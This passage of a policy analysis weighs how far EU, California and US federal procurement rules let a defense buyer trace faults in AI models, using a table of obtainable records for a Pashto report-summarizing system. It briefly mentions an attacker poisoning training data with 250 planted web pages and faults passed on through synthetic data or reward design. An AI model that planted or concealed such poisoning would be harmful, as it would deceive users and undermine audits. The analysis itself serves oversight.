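| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models generated it | No separate entry | Whether the developer used it |
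| Cleaning and filtering | Mainly the removal of illegal content | Curation methods, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Processing steps and their purpose |
| Dates | When collection ended | No separate entry | Collection period and first use in development |
| Design decisions | None | Key choices with reasons and assumptions; what the model is designed to optimize | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |

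The two public documents would let an investigator confirm or rule out some possibilities. If a model reproduces a passage from a website on the European list, the developer can't plausibly deny having crawled the site. For a corpus like C4, which draws on 15.9 million domains, the list would have about 1.6 million entries. But an attacker's 250 planted pages could easily be on small websites among the 90 percent of domains left off the list, and even for a listed domain, the list doesn't identify individual pages.

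The template's entry on synthetic data partly solves the "hidden heritage" problem, because an investigator who learns which model wrote the training examples can test whether that model has the same fault. That test would not be enough in a case like the owl experiments, where the trait came from the teacher's system prompt, which the template doesn't cover.

Neither public document gives the mixture, so a reader can't tell how heavily training relied on any listed source. Size ranges add little because they are so wide. The European template's middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion and a corpus a thousand times smaller.

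The technical documentation is far more useful for tracing faults, because it must give reasons for the main design choices and describe what the model is designed to optimize. Thorough documentation would have mentioned the reward behind GPT-5's goblins, but a developer might write only that it optimized for "helpfulness and style". Regulators who obtain the documentation must protect trade secrets in it, and a defense ministry has no right to a copy under these provisions.

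### Why the military exclusion doesn't free developers

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to an army but also offers it to the European public must still publish a summary and keep technical documentation. California exempts systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes only if they are available solely to a federal entity.

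Disclosure rules written for civilians help a defense buyer mainly with the general model. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in France and then fine-tunes the underlying model on classified reports for one ministry. The public summary would describe the chatbot's training data but not the classified reports, and the ministry's version might be exempt altogether. The ministry would have to require disclosure of the fine-tuning data in its own contract.

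A developer that sells in Europe already has to write most of the technical documentation a buyer would need, so it can't object that providing it would take too much staff time. It can still object that the contents are secret, but a confidentiality agreement would answer at least part of that objection.

### One purchase, record by record

Suppose a program office wants a system that summarizes field reports in Pashto and English. An integrator offers to fine-tune a closed frontier model on 20,000 old reports and host it on a government network. The office lists the records it will request.

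In the table, "available" means that developers already publish the record or a law requires them to. "Negotiable" means that federal guidance, an existing clause or the integrator's own control of the record gives the buyer a basis for negotiating access. "Refused" is a prediction that developers will decline to provide the record, because developers of closed frontier models generally keep it secret and none of the rules above entitles a buyer to it.

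| Record | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy and a model or system card | Available | Part of M-26-04's minimum |
| Broad list of data sources | Available | EU summary and California's documentation |
| Pashto test results | Negotiable | M-26-04 mentions comparisons across languages |
| System prompts and filters | Negotiable | On M-26-04's list of extra disclosures; xAI published Grok's prompt |
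| Source, date and version of each fine-tuning report | Negotiable | The integrator assembles the data from the government's own files |
| Exact model version, file hashes and notice of changes | Negotiable | A federal clause already requires notice of model changes in some purchases |
| Technical documentation written for EU regulators | Negotiable | It should already exist, but only regulators can demand it |
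| Yes-or-no answers about whether a text was in the training data | Negotiable | The developer can search its corpus without showing it to anyone |
| Mixture weights and filter versions | Refused | Ai2 publishes its own, but closed developers treat them as trade secrets |
| Reward programs and sample rollouts | Refused | OpenAI described one reward after a public fault but released no program |
| Checkpoints and model weights | Refused | M-26-04 advises agencies against demanding weights |

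Buyers' bargaining power is probably best used on the integrator's fine-tuning data, which is small enough for people to read in full and has faults that are fairly easy to test. The contract should state who owns the resulting records. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* notes that "data rights" in defense contracts cover the government's rights to use documentation and technical data, and advises companies to look for these clauses before accepting the terms. The program office should check for them at least as carefully.

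Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a recent precedent for notices of model changes, a clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, put into effect on October 19, 2026. The clause covers GSA purchases of language models that receive or produce government data, and its duties include reporting model changes and incidents. If the program office buys through a GSA contract, the clause may apply directly. Otherwise, the office can put similar requirements in its own contract. The clause holds the contractor responsible even when another company controls the model, so an integrator that promises these notices needs the same promise from the developer.

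This program office is better prepared than many. GAO's separate report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. Officials at those agencies and a fifth said their main difficulties included access to experts, contract terms, testing and data rights. Vendors sometimes offered AI tools before an agency had written any requirements, so nobody had listed the records to require. Some agencies buy AI as a service, which means they receive outputs but may never hold the model's files. Without those files, they can't check the model against a published hash.

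None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. If one program office persuades a developer to answer questions about its training data, the next office may never hear about it and may accept a refusal.

The program office could avoid every "refused" in the table by choosing Olmo 3, which is less capable than a frontier model. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for sorting routine reports, but it would be hard to defend if Olmo 3 missed warnings that the closed model caught.

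### Speed and documentation

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that new models are better and more robust than old ones. If he is right, delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty system. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of serious errors in summaries from 6 to 4 percent, and a unit processes 10,000 reports a month. Delaying the model three months for paperwork would then result in 600 more serious errors.

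But a fast rollout can also spread a fault quickly. If the new model has a flaw that raises its error rate on Pashto reports to 12 percent, and poor records add three months to the search for the cause, the unit could lose more than it gained. The unit can limit the damage by going back to the old model if somebody notices the flaw and the old model is still available.

GAO rejects part of the conflict, saying that responsible practices help the Department adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He stresses testing and training, which help operators understand a system's limits. The argument is convincing for testing, since commanders won't use a system they don't trust, but it is less obviously true of a list of training-data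 sources, which few commanders would read.

The 30-day deadline leaves little time for testing, but it doesn't have to prevent the Department from obtaining records. The documents marked "available" should exist when a model goes on sale, or soon after. For many of the others, the buyer needs the developer to promise at purchase to keep them and answer questions about them later. Negotiating that promise for each new model could take longer than a month, so it would make sense to put it in the main contract and apply it to every later version.

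Frequent updates make old model versions especially valuable as records, because developers have explained faults mostly by comparing versions. If the Department replaces its models every few months, the developer may already have withdrawn the version it needs. The January memorandum requires systems whose components can be replaced quickly, so an engineer could put an old model back and run the failed task again, if the contract guarantees access to that model.
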